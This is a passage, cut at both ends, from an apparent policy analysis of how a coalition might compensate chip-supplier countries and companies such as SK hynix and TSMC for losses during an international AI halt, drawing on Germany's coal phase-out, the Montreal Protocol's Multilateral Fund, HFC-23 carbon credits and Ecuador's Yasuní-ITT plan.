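| Value added (revenue minus purchases) | 28 | Shareholders, workers and the treasury |
| Operating profit | 25 | Shareholders and the treasury |
| Profit after 25% tax | 18.75 | Shareholders |
| Corporate tax | 6.25 | The treasury |
| Wages | 3 | Workers who lose their jobs |

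The last three rows add up to 28, the lost value added. A coalition that paid separately for lost operating profit and lost tax would pay the 6.25 in tax twice, because operating profit is measured before tax. Value added comes closest to what the country loses, although it overstates the loss if the laid-off workers find other jobs. Revenue overstates the loss far more, especially for Taiwan's server exports.

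A coalition could also pay twice for idle factories. If the supplier's factories are worth 90 on its books and a third of them stand idle, its accountants might write off 30. But a payment of 25 a year for lost profit already leaves the owners as well off as if those factories were running. A coalition should pay for either the write-off or the lost profit, and the write-off is usually cheaper in a long halt because it is paid only once.

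Lost profit is closer to lost revenue if the halt lowers prices instead of volumes. If chip prices fell by a third, a supplier with revenue of 100 would still make as many chips and spend as much on purchases, so its profit would fall by 33. Much of Korea's loss would come from lower prices.

Net profit is the least reliable measure. SK Hynix's net profit was 93.9 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, more than its revenue. Ansari and Kyal (2026), in *SK Hynix postQ*, attribute the unexpectedly high figure partly to favourable items outside the company's operations. In the third quarter, net profit fell by 58 percent while operating profit rose by 38 percent. A formula based on net profit would have recorded a large loss for that quarter, even though it was the best the business had ever had.

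Compensating only for lost jobs would cost the least. Google lists about 36,000 employees at SK hynix, and paying each of them 100 million won a year would cost 3.6 trillion won, about 1 percent of a year's operating profit at the third-quarter rate. But workers could lose a lot of bonus income without losing their jobs. In October SK hynix set aside about 10 trillion won of shares for employee compensation, or nearly 280 million won per employee.

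### How much the baseline matters

A baseline can go out of date within a year. In the second quarter of 2025, SK hynix reported then-record revenue of 22.23 trillion won and operating profit of 9.21 trillion (SK hynix, 2025). A year later, quarterly revenue was 79.32 trillion won, up 257 percent, and operating profit was 60.54 trillion, up 557 percent (SK hynix, 2026).

Suppose a halt halves all of SK Hynix's prices from their third-quarter level, cutting its quarterly operating profit to 31 trillion won. The loss then depends on what the coalition assumes the company would have earned without the halt.

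| Baseline | Operating profit per quarter (trillion won) | Loss per quarter (trillion won) | Bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 11.4 | None | None |
| Average of the first three quarters of 2026 | 60.5 | 29.5 | About $88 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, the peak | 83.3 | 52.3 | About $156 billion |
| Forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 | About 100 | About 69 | About $206 billion |

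Analysts at NH Investment & Securities made the forecast, Mediafax reported. Such forecasts miss even over short periods. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 5 percent below the analysts' consensus in the second quarter, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily, and 8 percent above it in the third, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). A coalition would need forecasts years ahead for a market that the halt had eliminated.

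The memory industry's past shows the risk of using peak profits as the baseline for compensation. TechPowerUp's *SK Hynix Announces 2Q24 Financial Results* (2024) shows that SK Hynix earned 6.47 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018 and did not earn 5 trillion in a quarter again until 2024. If a halt had begun in late 2018 with that peak as the baseline, the coalition would have spent more than five years paying for profits that the company would not have made anyway. But a baseline from 2024 would have been far too low by 2026, when quarterly profit was 15 times as high.

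Much of the current profit comes from scarcity. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix's prices for DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by a percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter. Total revenue rose by 32 percent, so most of the growth came from price. The fairness case for compensating these profits is weak. They came largely from American cloud companies, and American taxpayers would in effect go on paying shortage prices for memory that nobody needed.

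However, a state decides whether to join by comparing its options, whatever a neutral observer thinks it deserves. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and if Korea's government believes this, it will want payment for the profits the shortage would have brought. A reasonable compromise would cover those profits only for the years when signed contracts secure them, then reduce the baseline towards a long-run average.

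The compensation owed to Korea also depends on what would happen if it refused to join. Suppose it earns 100 from chips without a halt, 40 if the United States and China go ahead alone, and 35 if it joins them. Joining accounts for only 5 of the 65 that Korea loses, because most of its customers would stop buying anyway. The payers could therefore base compensation on a loss of 5 rather than 65 if they could credibly go ahead without Korea. If they could not, Korea's refusal would prevent the halt, and the relevant loss would be 65.

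### Germany's coal exit

Germany had to settle similar questions when it decided to close profitable power plants. In June 2018 it appointed a commission of political, business and social groups, which proposed in January 2019 that coal power end by 2038. A law of August 2020 made the 2038 deadline binding and set different terms for hard coal and lignite, a softer brown coal.

Owners of hard-coal plants could bid in annual auctions from 2020 to 2026 for payments to close. From 2027, the government could order the remaining plants to close without compensation, so owners had a reason to bid low while money was available. In the first auction, in September 2020, the Federal Network Agency accepted bids to close 4,788 megawatts of capacity for €317 million, or about €66,000 a megawatt.

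Auctions need competition, which lignite lacked. RWE and LEAG together controlled about 90 percent of lignite capacity, and their plants depended on adjacent mines. The government therefore negotiated with them and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. RWE received about €295,000 a megawatt, more than four times the auction price, although the comparison is inexact because lignite is cheaper to burn and the deal also affected mines. A halt coalition would probably face a similar lack of competition in some markets. It could perhaps auction payments among the many firms that assemble servers, but not for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

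European Union law required the European Commission to check that the payments were no larger than necessary. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes how the Commission's view of RWE's case changed. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2021 because Germany's figures assumed that lignite plants could run for another 48 to 70 years without the law. Some of the claimed profits extended to 2061. Germany had also left out fixed mining costs, which made the plants look more profitable, and had used price projections from 2018.

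The revised calculation of December 2022 was much more cautious. It counted lost profits only up to 2026, and only for units closing by March 2025. It took electricity and carbon prices from futures contracts, which let companies fix a price years ahead. For units that had already closed, it used the prices quoted in the two weeks before closure. It also assumed that electricity would have been up to 3.2 percent cheaper if the plants had stayed open, because they would have added to supply. Chip companies' claims need the same correction, because the memory factories they would have built would also have lowered prices.

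On this basis, RWE's lost profits had a present value of about €2.2 billion, discounted at 7.5 percent a year. The payment was discounted the same way because RWE would receive it in instalments up to 2029, which made it worth €1.7 billion. The Commission excluded the profits claimed for 2026, found that the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the value of the payment, and approved the payment on 11 December 2023.

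The Commission's test could show only that the €2.6 billion payment was not too high under one set of assumptions; it did not produce the figure. Parliament had written the amount into law in 2020, and Germany later calculated only as much lost profit as it needed to justify it. The sum did not change when RWE agreed in October 2022 to close its newest plants in 2030 instead of 2038, or when average electricity prices rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2022.

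The case also shows how much the payment depends on which losses are counted. By the time they closed, 14 of RWE's 16 units would have recovered their construction costs, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million. Paying only for stranded assets would therefore have required about a quarter as much as paying for lost profits. The Commission concluded that German law probably required no payment, since the state may restrict property for environmental reasons and had given the owners time to adjust.

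Germany paid partly to avoid litigation. RWE gave up its right to challenge the closures and the compensation, and the Commission counted this certainty in the deal's favour. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (2023) reports that the company had by then closed five power plant units and a briquette factory but had not yet received any of the money. Korean chipmakers might be less willing to wait for payment from a coalition of foreign governments.

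LEAG's 2021 contract could take effect only when its payment was approved on 18 November 2025, Udo Leuschner (2025) explains. The payment has two parts. One covers the fixed costs of early closure, including income support for workers and extra spending on old mines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The other covers lost profits, which a formula will determine when each plant closes. Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025) puts the fixed part at about €1.2 billion and the variable part at up to €550 million.

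Under a separate 2020 law, Germany promised its mining regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and new industry, about nine times the combined sum for the coal companies RWE and LEAG. A coalition that copied only the company payments would leave out most of the money Germany committed to make the coal exit acceptable.

The German method would be harder to apply to AI chips. People went on buying electricity after the plants closed, so anyone could look up its price and estimate what a closed plant would have earned. After three years of a halt, nobody would know what a frontier training chip would have cost without it, or how many would have sold. The closest substitute for electricity futures is a chipmaker's signed contracts, which run out after a few years.

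### How recipients can inflate a claim

A carbon-credit scheme shows what can happen when a payment depends on a quantity the recipient controls. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, as an unwanted by-product. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to polluters in rich countries.

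Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits, and destruction was cheap. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) gives a cost of about $13.6 million for the equipment and $35,000 a year to run it. One Chinese project expected 8.4 million credits a year. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, it would have recovered the equipment cost in about two months.

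This made waste valuable. A factory that produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant could earn about $3,500 in credits per tonne of refrigerant at that price. A factory with half the waste would earn half as much. The scheme's designers foresaw this and capped both the waste rate and the amount of refrigerant that could earn credits, but in 2010 a panel at the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body, questioned whether the caps worked.

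The factories' own monitoring data provide evidence that they responded to the money. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and that their total output of refrigerant seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) found most factories running just above the waste rate at which their credits would have been cut. EIA (2010) reported that yearly output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits, but had previously been lower or more variable. Carbon Market Watch and EIA were campaigning against the credits, but Schneider's findings support the same conclusion.

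The mechanism's board suspended the method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011) and cut the allowed credits by two-thirds in November 2011 (EIA, *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, 2011). Similar behaviour appeared under a related scheme in Russia, where Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gases increased sharply at two plants after crediting began in 2008 (Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*).

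The overall damage is less clear. Munnings and his co-authors examined 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that uncredited reductions probably almost offset the excess credits, partly because some of the rules were strict. Without denying that the rules rewarded waste, they conclude that the projects had little effect on net emissions on average. This is only slightly reassuring for a halt coalition, which would still overpay some recipients and underpay others even if its errors cancelled out overall.

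Better estimates of the baseline would not fully solve the problem, because a payer may accept a claim it knows to be inflated. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011) shows why. Suppose a new factory does harm of 100, or of 10 if someone pays it to clean up. Once the factory exists, the payer is better off paying, even if nobody would have built it without the prospect of payment. The developer foresees this and builds. The payer cannot credibly threaten to withhold the money, even if the game is repeated.

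A chipmaker that expected a halt could behave the same way by starting a factory, signing generous contracts with friendly customers, or relabeling ordinary server chips as AI chips. By the end of June 2026, SK Hynix had committed to $40.4 billion of future investment, up from $4.4 billion six months earlier. The boom is enough to explain that rise, but an auditor would struggle to tell a real expansion from one intended to increase a claim.

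The obvious defence is to pay nothing for any contract or factory begun after a cut-off date, preferably one before governments started negotiating. Calel's argument suggests that a coalition might abandon this rule once a new factory was ready to supply outsiders. Unlike the carbon-credit board, a halt coalition could stop the factory from opening by blocking ASML's delivery of the machines, so it would not have to buy out the owner.

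### Whom to pay

The state signs the treaty, so paying the state is the simplest way to meet the participation constraint. Its government can divide the money among companies, workers and regions. But the companies may receive too little and lobby for withdrawal, or a new government may spend the money on something else.

Paying companies directly reduces their reason to lobby, and the coalition can ask for a waiver of legal claims in return, as Germany did with RWE. If the payment is taxable, it also replaces lost tax revenue. In the first example, a payment of 25 to the supplier would restore the 6.25 missing from its country's treasury. But a company might pass the whole after-tax amount to its shareholders. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026.

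Shareholders have the weakest claim on public money. They accepted the risk of a volatile industry, and many live outside the country whose cooperation the coalition needs. Foreign investors own more than two-thirds of TSMC, so most of any payment passed on to its shareholders would leave Taiwan. Some of the money American taxpayers sent to Taiwan would come back to American investment funds. LEAG also has a foreign owner, the Czech energy group EPH.

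Workers and their towns are cheaper to help than companies and matter more to whether voters accept a halt. Wage support could also keep engineers in practice, but it would not replace tax revenue the government had already budgeted. The most workable arrangement is probably a payment to the state, with fixed shares for workers and affected regions and a smaller share for companies that sign waivers.

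### Contracts and investor claims

Long-term contracts can reduce a supplier's loss, but only by moving it to the customer. If a cloud provider owes SK Hynix 10 trillion won for memory and pays 6 trillion to settle, SK Hynix has lost at most 4 trillion. The coalition should deduct the 6 trillion from SK Hynix's claim, and the cloud provider may then ask its own government for help.

Whether lost orders were under contract matters. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that this includes volumes still under negotiation. The signed agreements cover much less. Their prices can move with the market within an agreed range, so multiplying the contracted volume by the lowest price in that range would give a verifiable minimum baseline.

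Foreign investors may also be able to claim compensation under trade and investment treaties, many of which let them take a government to arbitration if it seizes their property or treats them unfairly. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought such a claim against Germany in 2012 over the closure of its nuclear plants. It dropped the case in 2021, when Germany agreed to pay the four nuclear operators about €2.4 billion in total. Minority shareholders can sometimes claim too. In 2024 a tribunal ordered Korea to pay the American fund Mason Capital about $32 million because officials had interfered in a merger of two Samsung companies.

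Governments have good defences against these claims. A halt would apply to a whole industry, and many treaties contain exceptions for essential security. The halt agreement could also bar investors from one member state from suing another member state, although investors from non-members could still sue. A company's waiver might not bind its foreign shareholders, so a deal with SK Hynix might not settle every claim.

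A broken promise can strengthen a claim to compensation. German law had guaranteed nuclear operators a set amount of future output, and Germany's constitutional court held in 2016 that breaking this guarantee entitled them to compensation. Lignite operators had no such guarantee, so the European Commission refused to treat the nuclear exit as a precedent for them. A coalition that gave TSMC a ten-year production quota and cut it after three years could therefore face a stronger claim than one that had promised nothing.

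### Fixed sum, formula or insurance

Suppose a supplier earned 100 a year before the halt and the coalition expects it to earn 60 during the halt. The coalition could pay the supplier a fixed 40 or a share of its actual shortfall.

| Actual earnings in the halt | Fixed sum: payment (total income) | Whole shortfall: payment (total income) | 80% of shortfall: payment (total income) |
|---|---|---|---|
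| 30 | 40 (70) | 70 (100) | 56 (86) |
| 60 | 40 (100) | 40 (100) | 32 (92) |
| 80 | 40 (120) | 20 (100) | 16 (96) |

A fixed sum gives the supplier a full incentive to find other customers, because the supplier keeps whatever they pay. The supplier also can't increase its compensation by exaggerating its losses after the parties have signed. But the sum may be badly wrong, and a supplier that ends up with 70 may try to reopen the deal or leave.

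A formula that pays the whole shortfall removes that risk but also the incentive to sell. If the supplier finds 10 in new business, its payment falls by 10. Paying 80 percent of the shortfall lets it keep 2 of every 10, which may be too little to justify much effort. The coalition could instead link payments to orders across the industry, which no small supplier can influence. This would work for a maker of server parts, but not for ASML, which receives all of its industry's orders, and only partly for SK Hynix, which has about half the HBM market.

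Insurance would fix the payout before anyone knew whether a halt was coming. A state would pay a yearly premium and receive the agreed sum if a halt took effect. For a payout of $300 billion and a 2 percent chance of a halt each year, the premium would be at least $6 billion a year. Private insurers could hardly offer this, because Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would all claim on the same day, probably during a stock market crash. Governments would have to guarantee the payout, so the policy's value would depend on how likely they were to honor the guarantee.

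Insurance against a halt could make one more likely, because a government with a guaranteed payout would have less reason to resist it. Insurers normally worry about this effect, but here it would be welcome. Defining what triggers a payout would be harder. A signed treaty is easy to recognise, but if only a treaty counted, Korea would receive nothing for a voluntary pause by three American companies, which could cost it nearly as much in its first year.

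LEAG's arrangement suggests a way to combine these methods. A fixed payment could cover workers, cancelled building projects and other costs that the parties can list in advance, and a capped formula could cover lost profits. The European rules require an update if a coal plant closes more than three years after the award. Chip demand changes much faster than electricity demand, so the parties to a halt agreement would probably need to review the formula every year. The cap would protect the payers if the baseline turned out too high.

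## International funds that paid countries to stop production

Germany compensated its own companies from its own budget, but in a halt some governments would have to pay others, probably for many years. The longest-running example of such payments is under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

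China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs per person but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and they did not want to pay Western companies for substitutes. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying. They promised it $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

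### How the Fund collects and spends money

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's financial clause, requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying with the treaty, net of any savings. The money must come on top of other aid, and the Fund does not pay any part of a cost that another source already covers.

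A developing country can receive money only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) per person per year (United Nations Environment Programme [UNEP], 2013), either when the treaty took effect for it or at any later time before 1999. In September 2012, 148 countries qualified.

The other members pay according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget mainly by national income. Since only some countries pay into the Fund, their percentages are scaled up proportionally to total 100. If three countries with UN shares of 20, 10 and 10 percent were the only payers, they would pay 50, 25 and 25 percent.

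Every three years, a panel of experts estimates how much the developing countries will need. The members then negotiate a total, and the scale determines each payer's share. A payer may spend up to 20 percent of its contribution on its own projects in particular countries, according to the Multilateral Fund. Most of the rest is granted through the World Bank and three UN agencies.

An Executive Committee, with seven members from the paying countries and seven from the receiving ones, decides which projects to fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* requires members to seek consensus and, if that fails, to vote. A proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, a proposal backed by all seven from the paying countries and three from the receiving countries would have the necessary ten votes but still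 fail, because it would lack a majority among the receiving countries.

China and the United States both sat on this committee in 2025, in opposite voting groups. A halt coalition could use the same voting rule for payments, with supplier states in one group and payers in the other. Korea and the Netherlands could then stop the payers from changing the compensation formula, but could not raise their own payments without the payers' consent. This would protect them much more than the two-member Executive Council in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

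The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Contributions were smaller because some budgets include money left over from earlier ones. The 2024–2026 budget was $965 million, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that almost $429 million of it came from the previous period and about $11 million from interest. Contributing countries agreed to provide $175.2 million a year in new money. Counting the $429 million only once lowers the total to about $5.8 billion.

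In November 2026 the members met in Kigali and set a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money, nearly a third less than in the previous period.

### Which costs the Fund covers

The Executive Committee works from a list of eligible costs, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. For a company that makes CFCs, the list includes converting a factory to make a substitute, buying patents, retraining workers and adapting the technology to local conditions. It also includes the cost of retiring a factory early or leaving it idle, unless the owner replaces it with capacity to make substitutes. The Committee subtracts savings and checks whether a company has claimed any cost twice.

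Lost profit is not on the list. Under the annex, officials should consider how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues", but this is given as a reason to find new uses for old factories. The Committee can also approve costs that are not on the list, so a country could in principle have argued for compensation for lost profit case by case.

This omission would matter a great deal for memory chips. Suppose a company spends 10 to convert a production line from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory and 2 to retrain its staff, and then saves 3 on packaging. Its incremental cost is 9, so under the Fund's usual rules it would receive 9 in total, even if the line's revenue fell from 100 a year to 50.

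Recurring costs, such as more expensive raw materials, qualify only during a transition period. This limit suits a company switching to a new product, because its costs usually fall as it learns to make the product. Lost sales of frontier training chips would not shrink in the same way during an indefinite halt, and they might grow.

For most early projects, the Committee also refused to pay for capacity that a company had installed after 25 July 1995. A halt coalition would need a similar cut-off date.

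### The closure of CFC factories in China and India

At first the Fund mostly paid companies that used CFCs, such as refrigerator makers. In 1999 it also agreed to pay the two largest CFC producers in the developing world to stop production. Over ten years, China would receive $150 million to close all its CFC factories and India would receive $82 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). India's sum also covered the eventual closure of its capacity to make HCFCs, which are less harmful replacements for CFCs.

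China was making about 45,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and India about 22,600. The agreements therefore paid China about $3,300 and India about $3,600 per tonne of yearly production. These rates are close enough that neither country could easily complain that the other got a better deal. Chip suppliers would be harder to treat alike, because money is the only common unit for memory, processors and lithography machines.

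China and India both accepted production limits that fell each year, reaching zero in 2010. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* quotes an Indian government statement that the World Bank would run the project and that the money would compensate producers for meeting the annual limits. Auditors checked output each year, and the next instalment depended on the result. The Committee approved $21.8 million for China's first two instalments and about $13 million for India's first, which left more than four-fifths of each country's money for later instalments.

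China closed nearly all of its remaining CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years early. Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert* reproduces the announcement. India stopped in 2008. The Committee later changed both agreements so that factories could supply CFCs for asthma inhalers that some patients still needed, according to its Multilateral Fund report to the treaty's 22nd meeting. A halt agreement would probably need similar changes for permitted AI.

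It is unclear whether these payments covered lost profit. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) reported that India's grant would compensate producers for the losses they incurred in meeting the limits, which sounds like lost profit. The Executive Committee's report gives only a total for each country and does not divide it among factories, workers and profits. A factory's value also depends on what it can still earn, so a payment for retiring it early may include some future profit, even if it isn't labelled that way. The safest conclusion is that the Fund paid a negotiated price for closure and did not promise, in its published list of costs, to cover producers' lost profits.

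In a larger agreement in 2013, the Fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that the money would also retire production capacity that China was not using. Paying to retire idle factories prevents their owners from starting them up later, but it can also reward a company for having built too many.

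China agreed to dismantle the production lines concerned and to keep factories that received money from switching to making HCFCs as an industrial raw material. The second condition matters because the treaty restricts HCFCs that end up in the air but lets companies use them to make other chemicals. AI chips raise the same difficulty because they also have permitted and forbidden uses.

Under a separate agreement on China's use of HCFCs, the Multilateral Fund would release further instalments only after the government confirmed that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas. A compensation fund for an AI halt could likewise require a supplier state to show a working licensing system for chip exports before paying it.

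Even so, some foam factories in China broke the CFC ban, as Cuff reports in *Nations move to crack down on illicit CFC use*. In 2018, scientists measuring the air far from the factories found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. Emissions fell after the authorities intervened. A hidden training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so a halt fund would depend more on inspectors and on records of who owns the chips.

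Measurement does not settle every dispute either. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed a gap between the amount of HFC-23 that countries report and the larger amount that scientists detect. Companies once earned carbon credits for destroying this by-product. After years of monitoring, the members were still asking for more analysis.

### How much the money achieved

According to the Fund's own figures, its projects had eliminated about 86,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by the end of 1998, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does. Members as a whole have now phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Such figures count everything that stopped after a payment, so they do not show how much would have stopped anyway.

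In an early academic study, Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman (1996) called the Fund a "partial success story". Spending was slow. By November 1999 the Committee had approved about $1.04 billion for projects, including the agencies' fees, but the agencies had spent only $434 million by the end of 1998.

China and India both demanded a fund and joined the Montreal Protocol soon after getting one, which is the best evidence that the money mattered. But the treaty's trade restrictions took effect in the same period. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports of CFCs to those countries from 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its export markets.

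Korea and Taiwan, two of today's most important chip suppliers, help separate these two influences because both gave up CFCs without payment from the Fund. Korea ratified the treaty in 1992 and did not ask the Fund to pay for closing its CFC production. Taiwan could not join the treaty because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the rich countries' timetable anyway. Both exported large quantities of electronics and appliances to treaty members, and fear of losing those markets seems to have been a major reason they complied.

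Korea had much less to lose from giving up CFCs than it would from an AI halt. CFCs were a minor business for Korea, and the trade restrictions threatened a much larger one. Chips now make up more than half of Korea's exports, so a tariff on the rest might cost it less than a halt would. Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions and payments worked together on CFCs, because the restrictions made it costly to stay out and the payments made the threat seem fair to poorer countries. The coalition would find it harder to justify such a threat against Korea if it offered nothing in return.

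Substitutes made it cheaper to phase out CFCs. Large chemical companies could sell the replacements, and some stood to gain from a ban that forced customers to buy them. Many electronics firms, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water or found that they could skip the cleaning, and some saved money. The new products also led to patent disputes, so *Technological change production sector under Montreal Protocol* (2015), from the American think tank C2ES, recommended that the treaty's experts track patent expiry dates as well as prices.

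Developing countries also had until 2010 to stop making CFCs, while rich countries had to stop for most purposes by 1996. A Chinese factory could keep earning money for most of that time, so closing early cost it less. The Fund might have failed without the trade restrictions, the substitutes and the longer deadlines, but nobody can test this by rerunning the treaty without one of them.

### Why chips are harder to pay for

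The Fund is tiny compared with the chip industry. All its budgets since 1991 add up to about three days of Korean chip exports at the November 2026 pace. In the earlier example, using SK Hynix's average 2026 profit as the baseline produced a bill of about $88 billion a year for that company alone, which is 14 times everything the Fund has ever budgeted.

The Fund's payers were also richer than its recipients. Swedish taxpayers could see why they should help India buy safer refrigerators, but they might question paying Korea, whose chipmakers are earning record profits. A halt fund would have to present its payments as the price of an essential service, because an appeal to need would not persuade taxpayers.

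A more basic problem is that suppliers may lack an equally valuable product to switch to, though the size of this problem depends on how the halt is designed. If buyers want enough inference chips to replace the lost orders, TSMC's main cost is adapting its products to the inspectors' rules, and the Fund's list of incremental costs would cover most of that. Plan A comes fairly close to this case. If the coalition caps production or dismantles factories, no other product can replace the lost sales, and a fund that paid only for conversion would leave suppliers with nearly all of their losses.

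Longer deadlines would not work well for an AI halt either. A developing country that made CFCs for another ten years did limited extra damage. If one supplier could sell unmonitored AI chips for ten years after the others had stopped, outsiders could buy enough to defeat the halt. The coalition could still give a supplier more time to wind down production for permitted uses.

Paying Taiwan would also be legally difficult. The Fund pays the treaty's members and sets contributions using the United Nations scale, which excludes Taiwan. China would probably object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. A halt fund could instead pay TSMC, or pay through a bank or foundation, as long as Beijing could not block the transfers.

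The UN scale could still help divide the bill among the payers. The United States currently pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 percent. If they alone paid the $88 billion a year, the United States would owe about $46 billion and China about $42 billion. China, one of the Fund's main recipients, would become the second-largest payer in a halt. Korea also pays into the UN budget, so a coalition that used the full scale would bill Korea and compensate it in the same year.

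### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador tried to get other countries to pay it not to produce oil from three fields in Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, where some Indigenous groups live without contact with outsiders. The plan was called Yasuní-ITT, after the park and the three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini. The fields held about 850 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's proven reserves.

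President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil there permanently if others paid $3.6 billion over 13 years. This was about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from drilling, and the country would forgo the rest. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money. Contributors would receive certificates that entitled them to a refund if a later government drilled.

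The trust fund had received only about $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of what Correa had asked for, when he ended the plan in August 2013. Reported pledge totals range from about $116 million to $336 million, partly because some governments promised debt relief or aid for the park instead of cash for the fund. Correa said the world had failed Ecuador. The state oil company began pumping in 2016.

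His critics gave a different explanation. Correa's government kept preparing to drill while asking for money, and licensed oil production elsewhere in the park. Ecuador had also defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008, so its promise to refund contributors years later was not very reassuring. In early 2010 Correa publicly rejected the terms his own negotiators had worked out for the trust fund, and his foreign minister resigned.

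Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but Dirk Niebel, the development minister, refused to pay into the fund because other oil producers might ask for the same treatment. The financial crisis also left many governments short of money. Oil prices had risen, and by 2013 Correa valued the oil at about $18 billion, so a fixed payment of $3.6 billion was a much worse deal for Ecuador than it had been in 2007.

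Ecuador also had little bargaining power. If it left its oil in the ground, other producers could sell more, so total emissions would fall by less than the emissions from burning that oil. In this respect, Yasuní is a better guide to the prospects of Malaysia or Thailand than of Taiwan or the Netherlands.

In August 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuador's voters chose to stop drilling in the three fields, although no foreign government was offering to pay. By then the fields produced more than a tenth of the country's oil, and the government estimated the lost income at about $1.2 billion a year. Voters evidently thought protecting the park and its people was worth that much, or doubted that the oil income would reach them. The government began closing wells in August 2024 but said it would need until 2029 to close them all.

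### Assessed contributions and voluntary pledges

The Yasuní fund relied on voluntary government contributions, while the Multilateral Fund assigned each payer a share. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, doesn't pay anyone to stop producing, but it depends on pledges, as the Yasuní fund did. Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million* reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing at the November 2026 climate conference, and that Spain provided more than half of the total.

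| Fund and period | Amount sought | Amount promised | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, 1991–1998 | $983 million | $983 million | $858 million by November 1999 |
| Yasuní-ITT, to August 2013 | $3.6 billion over 13 years | $116 million to $336 million | $13.3 million |
| Adaptation Fund, November 2026 | At least $300 million a year | $50.2 million | Not yet known |
| Multilateral Fund, 2027–2029 | $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion | $695 million, including $335 million carried over | Not yet due |

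Assigned shares help when a country would lose by contributing alone but gain if every country contributed. Suppose ten countries would each gain 30 from a project that costs 100. If one country gives 10 on its own and this pays for a tenth of the project, it gets back only 3, so it keeps its money. If all ten agree to pay 10 each, each has a net gain of 20. Under the UN scale, a finance minister can tell parliament that the other countries are paying too, and can point to a formula that already existed.

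Assigned shares also let the Fund make long commitments. Its ten-year agreements with China and India spanned several three-year budgets, and both countries closed factories before receiving all the money. Doing so would have been riskier if each instalment had depended on a new appeal for donations.

But countries do not always pay their assessments in full. By November 1999 the payers had contributed 87 percent of what they owed for 1991 to 1998. The share paid fell from almost 92 percent of contributions due for 1995 to 82 percent of those due for 1998, although some of the later money may just have been late. Former communist countries whose economies had collapsed owed much of the unpaid money. If payers fell equally far behind on a bill of $88 billion a year, the suppliers would be about $11 billion short each year. An escrow account could cover a shortfall of that size for a while.

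The scale also sets only each payer's share of the total. The payers negotiate the total every three years, and in 2026 they agreed on far less than the experts had recommended. allAfrica's *Rwanda* gives the experts' estimate for 2027–2029 as $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, so the agreed budget is 43 percent below the lower figure. The shortfall may do limited harm to the ozone layer, because most of the work is finished and the Fund still had unspent money. A similar shortfall would do much more harm to a chip supplier that had closed factories expecting full payment. A halt treaty would therefore need to fix the formula for the total, as well as each payer's share, before the suppliers gave anything up.

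## What allies received for joining chip export controls

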